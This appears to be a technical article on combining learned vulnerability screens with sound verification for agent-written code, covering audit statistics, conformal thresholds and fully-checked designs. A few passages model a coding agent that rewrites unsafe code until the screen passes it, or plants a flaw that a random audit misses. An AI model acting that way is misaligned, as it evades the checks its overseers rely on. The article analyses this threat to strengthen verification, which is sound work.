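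The strongest argument for the screen is that many teams would otherwise verify nothing. Of the 200 live applications, 91% had at least one exploitable vulnerability. Compared with no verification, the screen looks very good:

| Choice | Machine cost | Unsafe functions accepted | Cost per additional unsafe function caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify nothing | $0 | 200 | n/a |
| Screen, then check flagged functions | $2.80 | 20 | 1.6 cents |
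| Check the unflagged functions too | $22.44 | 0 | 98 cents |

These figures use the same rate for the screen's time as for the checker's. If we used REVA's $13 for GPU time instead, the second row would cost about $15.60, or 8.7 cents per unsafe function caught, which is still very little.

A team whose only alternative is no verification should therefore use the screen. But a team that can already run the checker on flagged functions can usually afford to run it on the rest (the third row), unless writing their specifications takes people too much time. If a miss costs more than about a dollar, the screen's advantage over no verification doesn't justify stopping at the second row.

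It also assumes that the checker can test for the flaws that matter. In Deng's sample, 60% of the vulnerabilities were injection flaws or failures to control who can log in and what they can access. A checker for array bounds would detect none of these.

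## Can audits put a limit on what the screen misses?

The break-even loss depends on q, the chance that an unflagged function is unsafe. The running example assumes that q is 0.23%. A real team would have to measure q, which it can do by running the sound checker on a random sample of the functions that the screen passed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share u of the unflagged functions is unsafe. The chance that m randomly chosen ones all turn out safe is about (1 − u)ᵐ. A team that finds nothing can rule out any u that would have made this result unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the largest u it can't rule out satisfies

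(1 − u)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m·ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so

u ≈ 3/m

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

A clean audit of 300 unflagged functions therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the share that are unsafe. In the running example, that allows up to 88 unsafe functions among the 8,840 unflagged ones, when there are 20. A clean result is also weak evidence, because each of the 20 has only a 3.4% chance of being sampled, so the audit finds none of them about half the time (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50).

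A clean audit of 3,000 functions lowers the limit to 0.1%, or about 9 functions. It takes 300,000 seconds, which raises the design's total from 126,000 to 426,000 seconds and cuts the saving from 87% to 57%. But the screen in the running example would pass such an audit only about once in 4,000 attempts. The audit would usually find about seven unsafe functions, and the 3 in the formula then becomes 13.1. (It is 4.7 for one finding and 6.3 for two.)

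| Functions audited | Found unsafe | Upper limit on unsafe share | Unsafe functions allowed, of 8,840 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 88 | 84% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 140 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 9 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 7 | 0.44% | 39 | 57% |
| 8,840 | 20 | exact count | 20 | −1% |

The limit also gives a minimum for recall, because the checker confirmed 180 unsafe functions among the flagged ones. If the screen missed at most 39 others, recall is at least 180/219, or 82%.

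The required sample doesn't grow with the batch. For a million functions from the same source, an audit of 3,000 would reduce the saving only from 87.4% to 87.1%. However, a limit of 0.1% would then allow up to 884 unsafe functions. The time people spend on the audit may matter more than the lost saving. The checker needs assumptions for every audited function, including those whose specifications the team had hoped to write later. At a minute each, 3,000 functions take 50 hours.

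Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the loss from a miss. At that limit, skipping the remaining checks saves money if a miss costs less than $2.22, the price of machine time for 1,000 checks. For the network-facing parser, q would have to be below about 1 in 5 million. Establishing that would take about 15 million clean audits, which would cost far more than checking the code.

### What to sample, and how often

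Lawyers use the same test when a classifier sorts documents for a court case. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile *elusion*, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice called "accept on zero", in which the lawyers stop reviewing if a random sample of the pile contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again.

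Repeating the test until it passes breaks the guarantee. A pile in which 1% of functions are unsafe passes an audit of 300 about 5% of the time. If a team makes ten attempts, retraining its screen after each failure without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is 40%. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts allowed, each gets 0.5%, and the limit after a clean audit becomes 5.3/m.

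In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based screen for code-injection flaws on ClawHub, a registry of add-on packages for AI agents. The screen's first stage excluded 15,320 packages that contained code. They audited a random sample of 200 of these and found one vulnerable package, which puts the upper limit on the vulnerable share at 2.4%, or about 370 of the excluded packages.

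They got a much better estimate by searching the excluded packages with extra rules for dangerous operations that the first stage might overlook. The results suggested that the screen had missed about 39 packages, for a recall of about 89%. Almost all the misses occurred because the screen did not scan JavaScript files ending in `.mjs` or `.cjs`. A targeted search can find only the kinds of miss that somebody thought to look for, so it complements a random audit but can't replace it.

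The group's audit also did not sample packages that passed the first stage but produced no finding in the second, so the group could not put a limit on the flaws missed there. A team should therefore sample from all the code it accepted without a proof. Sampling only the functions that the screen scored would leave out the code that, as Evron warns, never reaches the model.

### When an audit ends undecided

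The verifier can time out on an audited function, as on any other. If 5.4% of runs time out, as in the collection Kolyakov's group reran, an audit of 300 functions would leave about 16 undecided.

If the team drops those 16 and the other 284 are safe, the limit appears to be 1.06%. But the checker may have failed on the long, complicated functions that are most likely to be unsafe. Replacing the 16 with newly drawn functions has the same problem. If the team counts all 16 as unsafe, the limit is about 8%, four times the prevalence before screening.

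The higher figure is the correct one until a longer run, another tool or a person settles the undecided cases. Election auditors follow a similar rule. If an auditor can't find a sampled ballot, the method in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) substitutes a ballot with the worst possible effect on the statistical test. A software team could instead restrict its claim to functions that the checker can decide, but it would then have no limit on what the screen misses in the other functions.

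### Choosing the threshold with conformal risk control

An audit measures the misses after a team has set the threshold. *Conformal risk control* sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays at or below a chosen target, α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for a wide range of errors. For a screen, it works like this:

1. Train the screen and then leave it unchanged.
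2. Collect n unsafe functions that played no part in the training. These are the *calibration set*.
3. Score each one with the screen.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of calibration functions that score below it.
5. Apply that threshold to new code.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 unsafe functions and the target is 10%. Then (k + 1)/20 must be at most 0.1, so the threshold can miss at most one calibration function. If the three lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38, the team sets the threshold at 0.31.

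The screen will miss a new unsafe function only if the function scores below 0.31, which would give it the lowest or second-lowest score of all 20. If it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, the chance of this is 2/20, which is the 10% target. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new function.

That "if" is the assumption of *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration functions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, so nothing systematic sets the new one apart. Under this assumption, conformal risk control limits misses however poor the screen is, but it doesn't guarantee any saving. A screen with random scores would meet a 10% target only by flagging about 90% of all code.

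A strict target requires a large calibration set, because 1/(n + 1) must be at most α even when k = 0. If 2% of functions are unsafe, a team has to check about 50 randomly chosen functions to find each unsafe one. Functions from public vulnerability databases would take less work to collect, but they are not exchangeable with an agent's new code.

The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. With 19 functions and one allowed miss, the chosen threshold's real miss rate has a 42% chance of being above 10% and an 8% chance of being above 20%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which keeps the error below the target with high probability. The table gives the smallest calibration set for each method.

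| Target miss rate | Unsafe functions needed, on average | Checks to find them | Unsafe functions needed, with 95% confidence | Checks to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 450 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 1% | 99 | 5,000 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50,000 | 2,995 | 150,000 |

The figures for 95% confidence again follow the rule of three. If a threshold misses none of 299 unsafe functions, its miss rate is at most about 1%. For a 0.1% target, a team would have to verify at least five whole batches of 10,000 before it skipped anything.

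Choosing between several screens also takes more data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies a classifier that silences false alarms in intensive care. Its statistical correction gets stricter with each candidate policy. When the researchers first chose the candidates on separate data, they could certify a policy in 8 of 15 test splits, up from 1.

### Uses on code

Researchers have applied these methods to code, but none of the examples below puts a limit on how many vulnerabilities a learned screen misses. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) comes closest. Its tool, Prom, compares each new piece of code with calibration examples and flags model predictions that look unreliable. Across 13 models, including four bug detectors, it flagged 96% of wrong predictions on average and fewer than 14%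 of correct ones. A pipeline could send the flagged functions to the checker, but the 96% measured in these tests doesn't guarantee a minimum for other code.

*Selective Code Generation under Correctness and Security Risk* applies conformal risk control to AI-written code. The system generates eight candidate programs per task, groups them by whether they pass the tests and a static analyser, and accepts code only if the largest good group is big enough. It accepted good code in 82.6% of cases and let through no code that failed either check. Accepting the first candidate let through bad code 42% of the time.

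The experiment used only 13 prompts. If each counts as one independent trial, zero failures rule out only failure rates above about 21%. "Good" means that the supplied tests and the analyser found no faults, which is much weaker than a proof. The system also tests every candidate, so it doesn't save checks as a screen does.

### An average over many functions

If `put` passes the screen, a limit of 0.1% on the whole pile doesn't establish that its write stays inside the array. The limit would be the same whether `put` was the faulty version or the corrected one. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods in general, which don't directly give assurance about a particular prediction. A proof about `put` would establish that its write stays inside the array, within the proof's model and assumptions.

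One group of functions can also be much less safe than the average. Suppose 500 of the 8,840 unflagged functions are parsers. A clean audit of 3,000 functions would include about 170 parsers, so the limit for parsers alone is about 1.8%. All 9 of the unsafe functions that the overall limit allows could be parsers. To get a limit of 0.1% for parsers, the team would have to check all 500, and it would then have a proof for each one and no need for a statistical limit.

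The audit limits the share of *unflagged* functions that are unsafe, whereas conformal risk control limits the share of *unsafe* functions that go unflagged. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) draws a similar distinction for security alerts, where the guarantee does not directly limit the error rate among the alerts that a system handles automatically. For a screen, the distinction matters when the prevalence of unsafe functions changes. If prevalence rises from 2% to 7.2% while the miss rate stays at 10%, the conformal limit still holds, but q rises from 0.23% to 0.86%.

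### Where the limits fail

A random audit needs no assumption about who wrote the code, because the randomness comes from the team's own sampling. The limit holds for the batch the team sampled, and applies to next month's code only if that code is similar. Conformal risk control always depends on this similarity, because its calibration functions come from earlier code.

A new version of the coding agent or the screen can make a calibrated threshold wrong. UniXcoder-Base-Nine's recall fell so far on Claude's code that a threshold calibrated on PrimeVul would have been badly wrong there. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept eight small models and their test questions the same but changed the numerical precision or the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model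 spreads its probabilities. In one comparison, the models' answer sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration, but only 63.9% on average when they didn't. Other combinations of model and test showed mild losses or none.

**A new kind of task.** Wang and colleagues trained a detector called Vulde on vulnerabilities from 2012 to 2014. Its F1 score fell from above 0.8 on code from the same period to below 0.3 on code from 2015 to 2023. In an early example of freeing memory twice, both calls are in one function, while in a later one the fault appears only when several threads run the same clean-up routine. A new programming language can also lower performance. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained a probe on a coding model's internal activations to predict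 whether the model had judged a program correctly. The chance that the probe ranked a right judgement above a wrong one fell from 76% to 67% when the language changed.

Tests that detect a shift in the data may not show how much the shift matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70% and barely correlated with the test results.

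When defects are clustered, auditing whole tasks gives less information than auditing the same number of functions individually. Suppose the 8,840 unflagged functions come from 100 equally large tasks, and all 20 unsafe ones are in a single task. Sampling 3,000 functions individually finds at least one of them almost every time. But if the team saves effort by auditing 34 whole tasks, also about 3,000 functions, it has a 66% chance of missing the bad task. If it does, applying the rule of three to the function count gives a limit of 0.1%, when the real share is 0.23%. The correct sample size is 34 tasks, which gives a limit of about 9% on the share of tasks with a defect. Calibration sets have the same problem, since 19 copies of one flaw contain little more information than one copy. Copying is common in practice, and the same study found 2,538 groups of near-duplicate packages in ClawHub.

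A coding agent that knows about the screen can defeat a correctly calibrated threshold by rewriting an unsafe function until it passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to allow for an adversary by calibrating on the worst variant of each example. This works only if the team can specify all the permitted variants in advance, and a coding agent's rewrites are not limited to a specified set.

A random audit still gives a valid limit in this case if the agent can't predict or influence the sample. However, an agent trying to plant a flaw may need only one, and a random audit of 3,000 of the 8,840 functions has a 66% chance of missing a single unsafe function.

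### What re-auditing requires

After a change to the coding agent, the screen or the kind of task, the team needs a fresh random sample, because clean results from before the change don't count towards the new limit. If one of these changes every month and the team produces 10,000 functions a month, it has to run 3,000 audits each month to keep the 0.1% limit, and its saving stays at 57%.

Smaller audits can't be pooled across a change. Ten clean monthly audits, each of 300 unflagged functions, put a limit of 0.1% on the average share that were unsafe over the ten months. But the share could still have been zero in nine of those months and 1% in the other, perhaps just after an update.

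Recalibrating the threshold takes more work because the team needs new unsafe functions, not just new functions. It could verify every function in the first batch after a change. In the running example, this takes 1,000,000 seconds and yields about 200 unsafe functions, enough for a target of 1% with one miss allowed. A team that runs several versions at once could calibrate each separately and use the lowest threshold for all of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the equivalent rule for answer sets is valid for every configuration in the calibration data, but the rule does not cover a version the team has not yet calibrated.

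## Which designs use a learned model and still check everything?

An audit can limit misses but can't eliminate them, because the pipeline still accepts unproved code. Other designs avoid misses by never letting the learned model accept code, so every function that enters the codebase has passed a sound check. The model may still order the checks, reject code, propose part of a proof, or direct the checker's effort.

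One way to test a design against this rule is to imagine that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. In the screen-then-verify design, the attacker could get all 200 unsafe functions accepted by giving them low scores. In the designs below, the attacker could waste time, block good code or leave runs undecided, but could not get an unsafe function accepted. This holds only within the limits of the checker's machine model, bounds and specification, and only if the team rejects undecided functions.

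### Checking suspect code first

The smallest change to the pipeline is to check the flagged functions first and then the rest. In the running example this takes 1,010,000 seconds, 1% more than checking everything without a screen, but the team finds most unsafe functions sooner. After 126,000 seconds, or 35 hours on one processor core, the team has found 180 of the 200 unsafe functions. Finding that many in random order would take about 249 hours. On average, an unsafe function turns up after 118,000 seconds instead of 500,000.

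Early warning is useful when coding agents may copy a flaw into new code before anyone finds it. The drawback is that proofs for unflagged safe functions arrive later, after about 568,000 seconds on average instead of 500,000.

The guarantee holds only if unchecked functions stay out of the release. If the team runs out of time and releases them anyway, the design becomes equivalent to screen-then-verify.

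### Discarding candidates before the check

An agent can write several versions of the same function and replace any that the screen flags. The checker can then run on every version that passes the screen. Camporese and Massacci's repair filter works this way, but it uses a test suite instead of a sound checker.

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 candidates and half are unsafe, close to the rate ESBMC found in the FormAI programs. The screen again has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

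| | Discarded | Kept, then checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Safe | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Screening takes 10,000 seconds, and checking the candidates that pass takes 500,000. The checker rejects the 500 unsafe candidates that the screen missed and accepts 4,500 safe ones, so the two steps together average 113 seconds per accepted function. Without the screen, the checker would take 1,000,000 seconds and accept 5,000 functions, an average of 200 seconds each.

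In general, let p be the prevalence, r the recall and e the false positive rate. A share (1 − p)(1 − e) of the candidates is safe and survives, and a share p(1 − r) is unsafe and survives. The time per accepted function is

(s + v·[(1 − p)(1 − e) + p(1 − r)]) / [(1 − p)(1 − e)]

compared with v/(1 − p) without a screen. The saving shrinks quickly as unsafe candidates become rarer:

| Unsafe candidates | With the screen | Without it | Time saved | Writing time per candidate that cancels the saving |
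|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 113.3 s | 200.0 s | 43% | 390 s |
| 20% | 104.2 s | 125.0 s | 17% | 150 s |
| 7.2% | 102.1 s | 107.8 s | 5% | 48 s |
| 2% | 101.4 s | 102.0 s | 0.7% | 6 s |

The last column is included because the calculation leaves out the cost of writing new candidates. The screen rejects a tenth of the safe candidates, and the agent has to write replacements. At 2% prevalence, the screen loses money if writing a candidate costs as much as six seconds of checking.

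If the agent learns to write unsafe code that the screen passes, the team loses time. If half the candidates were unsafe and the screen caught none of them (a recall of zero), each accepted function would take 213 seconds, slightly more than with no screen.

Discarding has two other drawbacks. A screen may reject the same correct solution every time, perhaps because it contains a long nested loop, so the agent would never get that function verified. A team can prevent this by sending a candidate straight to the checker after, say, five rejections. When a candidate is discarded, the agent also misses the counterexample that the checker would have produced to guide the repair.

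### Deciding where to be precise

Another option is to run a fast, coarse, sound analysis on the whole program and let a learned rule choose which parts deserve a slower, more precise one. Oh, Yang and Yi (2015), in *Learning a Strategy for Adapting a Program Analysis via Bayesian Optimisation*, illustrate this with a short program, here with new variable names:

```c
i = 0; j = 0; k = 1;
i = k;
k++;
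j = i;
assert(j > 0);
```

The coarse analysis keeps one range per variable for the whole program. The range for `j` has to include its starting value of 0, so the analysis can't prove the assertion. A precise analysis computes a new range at every line, which takes much more computation. Only `i` and `j` need precise tracking here. The single range for `k` is "1 or more", so `i` is at least 1 after the second line and `j` is at least 1 after the fourth.

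If the rule picks `i` and `k` instead, the proof fails, but the analysis doesn't reach a false conclusion, because it gives every variable the rule leaves out a coarse range that covers all the values the variable ever takes. In the selectively unsound analysis that Heo's group tested, by contrast, a bad choice could hide a bug.

The rule scores each variable with a weighted sum of 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether the variable is local or increases by one, and picks the top 10%. Oh and colleagues looked for the weights that produced the most proofs when they ran the analyser on 20 training programs. Each trial was slow, so they used Bayesian optimisation, a method that selects the next weights to try based on earlier results.

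They then applied the rule to ten other programs and repeated the whole experiment with five random splits. The table gives the totals for a version that also chooses which procedures to analyse separately for each place that calls them.

| Analysis | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse everywhere | 14,055 | 219 s |
| Precise where the rule chooses | 18,918 | 717 s |
| Precise everywhere | 20,574 | 24,565 s |

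The learned rule obtained 75% of the additional proofs using 3.3 times as much computation as the coarse analysis, while full precision used 112 times as much as the coarse analysis.

That leaves 1,656 properties that only full precision could prove. Rerunning the precise analysis on every program to prove them would bring the total time to 25,282 seconds, longer than using full precision from the start. The design therefore saves time when the learned analysis proves everything in a program, or when a team can pass individual unproved properties to another checker.

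The rule did less well on new programs. The version that chooses only variables obtained 84% of the additional proofs on the training programs and 70% on the new ones. This drop leaves more properties unproved, whereas a similar drop in a screen's recall would let more unsafe code through.

*Data-Driven Context-Sensitivity for Points-to Analysis* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2017) uses pointer analysis to prove that type conversions, or casts, in Java programs can't fail. A learned rule chooses which methods to analyse separately for different calling contexts. The totals below are for the four large test programs on which the fully precise analysis finished.

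| Analysis | Casts left unproved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse everywhere | 6,055 | 103 s |
| Precise where the rule chooses | 3,288 | 122 s |
| Precise everywhere | 2,785 | 2,873 s |

The learned version was almost as fast as the coarse one but left 18% more casts unproved than full precision did. On a fifth program, jython, it took 105 seconds, while full precision did not finish within 90 minutes. Learning the rule took 54 hours, and it would take about 70 runs over the first four programs to save that much time. Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) report in *A Machine-Learning Algorithm with Disjunctive Model for Data-Driven Program Analysis* that the same approach also works for range analysis of C.

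### Choosing the tool

The choice of verification tool can matter more than the difficulty of the program. In an example from *MFH* (Su, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a loop adds 2 to `x` until it reaches 268,435,455 or more, and the program then asserts that `x` is even. The loop runs about 134 million times. CPAchecker and ESBMC timed out, and CBMC ran out of memory before it could start the proof. AISE, a tool that uses abstract interpretation, proved the assertion in 0.16 seconds.

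A learned *selector* reads the program and predicts which tool will succeed. If every tool in the pool is sound, a wrong prediction leads only to a failed run, and the team can try the next tool.

Early selectors counted features such as loops and pointers. *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (Leeson and Dwyer, 2022) shows why counting isn't enough, using two programs that contain the same statements in a different order. In the first, the loop body changes `x`, so the loop ends after one iteration and the assertion holds. In the second, the loop body changes `y`, so the loop never ends and the program never reaches the assertion. The two programs have identical feature counts, but a bounded checker can prove the first and may fail on the second.

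Graves selects a verification tool using a graph of the program that includes the order of statements and the flow of data between them. Its evaluation covered ten tools and more than 8,000 problems. On the test set, Graves verified 9% more problems than the best single tool.

Su and colleagues' selector, MFH, chose a tool that succeeded on 91.5% of tasks, compared with 89.0% for Graves and 48.1% for a random choice. If every failed run lasted until the 15-minute limit, wrong choices would waste an average of 77 seconds per task with MFH, 99 with Graves and 468 at random. When the researchers renamed variables and rewrote loops without changing what the programs do, MFH's success rate fell by one percentage point and Graves's by 2.5.

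A selector can also choose backup tools in case the first one fails. *PeSCo 2.1* (2023) runs a quick solver on the task, then uses the result to predict a sequence of tools to try.

One unsound tool in the pool is enough to break the guarantee. Beyer, Kanav and colleagues (2025), in *Construction of verifier combinations from off-the-shelf components*, point out that the danger is greatest when several tools run in parallel and the system takes the first answer, because an unsound tool can finish before the sound ones. To address this, they have a second tool validate the verifier's *witness*, a record of the reasons for its verdict, before the system accepts the answer.

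Validation lowered the tools' competition scores by about 10% and still missed some errors. On 5,400 tasks, two of the eight tools produced two wrong proofs each, because a validator can have bugs too. MFH's training deducts two points for a wrong proof and awards two for a right answer. This makes the selector less likely to choose an unreliable tool, but a team that wants a guarantee should remove such a tool from the pool.

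### Choosing the settings

A model can also choose the settings for a single tool. FuSeBMC-AI, which Alshmrany, Aldughaim and colleagues (2024) describe in *FuSeBMC AI*, generates tests using fuzzing and bounded model checking. For each program, its model scores 384 combinations of settings, and the tool uses the one with the best score. In a 2024 competition, it used 3% fewer resources overall than with the default settings, and about 86% fewer in one category with no loss of test quality.

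Some of those settings would not be safe for a model to choose in a verifier. Changing the solver affects only how long a proof takes, but the settings also include the loop bound, which the model can set to 10. A low bound means fewer tests from a test generator, but it can mean a weaker proof from a verifier. A team could still let the model choose the bound if the team kept unwinding assertions on.

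The same caution applies to any setting that turns off a check or adds an assumption. *Automatically Tailoring Static Analysis to Custom Usage Scenarios* (2020) presents TAILOR, a tool that searches for the best configuration of an analyser for a given program without changing the analyser's soundness.

### Proposing invariants

Finding a loop invariant is hard, but checking one is much easier. A language model can therefore guess, and the checker can accept or refuse the guess. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built VerIbMC around this idea, using ESBMC as the checker. One of their examples, here with new variable names, is a loop in which `nondet()` can return any integer:

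```c
int i = 1, gap = nondet();
while (i <= 10) { gap = 10 - i; i++; }
assert(gap < 10);
```

An invariant has to pass three tests. It must hold before the first round, each round must preserve it, and together with the end of the loop it must imply the assertion. VerIbMC works in stages:

1. ESBMC tries to verify the program without help.
2. If that fails, an ordinary program generates simple comparisons between variables and constants, and ESBMC keeps those that pass the first two tests. Here it keeps `i >= 1` and `i >= 0`, which are true but too weak.
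3. A language model proposes an invariant. In the example it suggests that `gap` is 0 and that either `i` is 1 or `i + gap` is 11.
4. ESBMC rejects the whole proposal, because `gap` can start at any value. VerIbMC then splits the proposal and tests each part. ESBMC refuses "`gap` is 0" but accepts the rest.
5. When the loop ends, `i` is at least 11, so `i + gap = 11` means that `gap` is at most 0. This proves the assertion.

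Half of the model's proposal was wrong, and the proof is still correct. If no proposal works within the limits, VerIbMC reports "unknown".

Pirzada and colleagues tested five locally run models on 499 problems. The best set-up solved 431 (86.4%) in the best of three runs. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, solved 342 with the second stage and 307 without it. ESBMC and the simple comparisons solved 75 without a language model. A weaker model therefore left more programs undecided, but it did not make the accepted proofs less reliable.

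The count of 431 solutions includes 14 that hold only if integers can grow without limit. Those 14 are not proofs about the compiled program, so the stricter total is 417. The problem comes from how the checker models arithmetic, not from the language model.

The AI-written proofs of whole libraries described earlier follow the same pattern on a much larger scale, with Claude writing the proofs and Rocq's kernel checking them. The pattern works as long as the model can't change what the checker has to prove. VerIbMC meets this condition because the assertion stays in place whatever the model proposes. In LeanGuard, the model could remove entries from the list of dangerous operations, so a wrong removal could hide a bug.

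### Proposing repairs

When a model proposes a repair, it changes the program, so the checker has to start again on the new version. *A New Era in Software Security*, by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, describes ESBMC-AI, which repairs C programs this way. ESBMC checks the program, and if it finds a fault, the system gives the code and the counterexample to a language model. ESBMC then checks the model's new version, and the cycle repeats until a version passes.

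In one example, a program cubes 77 to get 456,533 and then squares the result. The answer is more than 200 billion, far too large for a 32-bit integer. GPT-3.5 found no problem with the program, even when asked about overflow. After it received ESBMC's report, it switched to a larger integer type, and the new version passed.

They tested the system on 50,000 of the AI-written FormAI programs. The repair rate depended on the kind of fault:

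| Fault | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow when reading input with `scanf` | 90.4% |
| Division by zero | 86.5% |
| Overflow in an addition | 70.3% |
| Access outside an array | 69.7% |

When the model fails to repair a fault, the attempt wastes time, but the check still catches the fault. A repair that deletes the faulty calculation could still pass the check, so at least three experienced engineers reviewed each patch in the study. A team couldn't give that much review to everything an agent writes.

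### Starting with a cheap sound test

The screen saves time by settling most functions in about a second. A sound test can do the same if it is simple enough, and any function it passes has a proof.

The type system of the programming language Rust is one such test. In ordinary "safe" Rust, the compiler prevents the use of freed memory and adds a bounds check to any array access that it can't prove is within range. If someone translated the faulty `put` into safe Rust, a call with `i` equal to 8 would stop the program instead of writing past the end of the array. A team would not need a separate proof that the program never writes outside an array, but if they also needed to know that it never crashes, they would still have to run a checker such as Kani.

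Rust also has `unsafe` blocks, in which programmers can use operations that the compiler does not check. Someone has to verify these, along with any safe code they rely on:

```rust
pub struct Buf { data: [i32; 8], len: usize }

impl Buf {
    pub fn new() -> Buf { Buf { data: [0; 8], len: 0 } }
    pub fn grow(&mut self) { self.len += 1; }
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> i32 {
        if i < self.len { unsafe { *self.data.get_unchecked(i) } } else { 0 }
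    }
}
```

The `unsafe` read in `get` stays inside the array only if `len` is at most 8. `grow` contains no `unsafe` block, so the compiler accepts it, but after nine calls `len` is 9 and `get(8)` reads past the end. A team that verified only the functions containing `unsafe` would never examine `grow`, where the mistake is. `len` is private, so only code in the same module can change it directly, and the team can limit its check to that module.

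Suppose the 10,000 functions in the running example are in Rust, and assume that 90% are in modules without `unsafe` blocks. The checker would run only on the other 1,000, which would take 100,000 seconds, compared with 126,000 for screen-then-verify. This design would miss no memory-safety bugs as long as the `unsafe` code in the program's libraries is sound and the compiler is correct, but the compiler can have bugs like the one Faisal describes.

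For C, range analysis could serve as a similar quick test. The screen's condition for saving time, s < (1 − f)·v, still applies if f is the share of functions that range analysis can't prove safe. If range analysis takes one second per function and proves 80% of them safe, the total is 10,000 + 2,000 × 100 = 210,000 seconds. That is 84,000 seconds more than screen-then-verify, or about $1.87 at 8 cents per core-hour, and it avoids all 20 misses. The remaining functions are probably harder, though, and if they account for half of all checking time, the total rises to 510,000 seconds.

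*Conditional verifiers* split the work of checking a single function between tools. Suppose range analysis proves that a function's writes stay within bounds whenever its input `mode` is 0, but can't prove it for other values. It passes the condition "`mode` is 0" to a bounded model checker, which explores only the remaining runs. Together the two tools cover every run if the condition is correct. If the condition wrongly included `mode` 1 as well, the model checker would skip those runs and neither tool would have verified them.

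Teams have long used simpler sequences. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a Microsoft system for checking device drivers that ran one verifier, Corral, for up to 1,400 seconds and then switched to another, Yogi. In a sequence like this, the second tool starts again on the whole program and loses the first tool's partial progress.

### Keeping proofs for unchanged code

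One of the largest savings comes from reusing old proofs, which needs no model. If a function, its specification and the contracts it relies on have not changed, its old proof is still valid. The pipeline can store a fingerprint of these with each proof and rerun the checker only when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint should also cover the checker's version and settings, so that fixing a bug in the checker triggers new runs.

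Suppose an agent edits 300 of the 10,000 functions in a day. Fifty of the edits change a contract, and each of those functions has four callers that the agent didn't edit. The checker has to run on 500 functions, which takes 50,000 seconds instead of 1,000,000.

The saving is smaller if the checker reads the bodies of called functions instead of relying on contracts, because an edit affects every function that calls the edited one, directly or indirectly. It is smaller still for proofs about a whole compiled program, where one edit can change the machine code in many places. A batch of entirely new code, like the one in the running example, has no old proofs to keep.

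### The backup that a learned Bloom filter has

Another well-known system puts a learned classifier in front of an exact method and still has no false negatives. A *Bloom filter* is a compact summary of a set, such as a browser's list of malicious web addresses. Looking up an address returns either "definitely not on the list" or "possibly on the list". The filter can flag an address that isn't on the list, but it never misses one that is.

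The filter runs each listed address through several hash functions. Each function picks a position in a long row of bits, and the filter sets those bits to 1. To look up an address, the browser runs it through the same functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the address can't be on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1.

A *learned Bloom filter* adds a classifier that flags most of the listed addresses by their appearance. The designers run the classifier on the complete list in advance and put every address it misses into a small ordinary Bloom filter, the *backup*. When the classifier doesn't flag an address, the browser checks the backup, so every listed address triggers an alarm from one or the other.

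Suppose the list has a million addresses and the classifier recognises 900,000. The backup then holds only the other 100,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry, so the backup takes 0.12 megabytes instead of 1.2 for the whole list. The classifier saves space if it takes up less than the 1.08 megabyte difference.

The screen-then-verify design has the classifier but not the backup. A learned Bloom filter can have a backup because its designers have the complete list of addresses it must catch. A software team has no such list of its unsafe functions. To find the 20 that the screen missed, the team would have to check all 8,840 unflagged functions, then do the same for the next batch. It could keep a list of flaws the checker has already found, but this would catch only copies of them.

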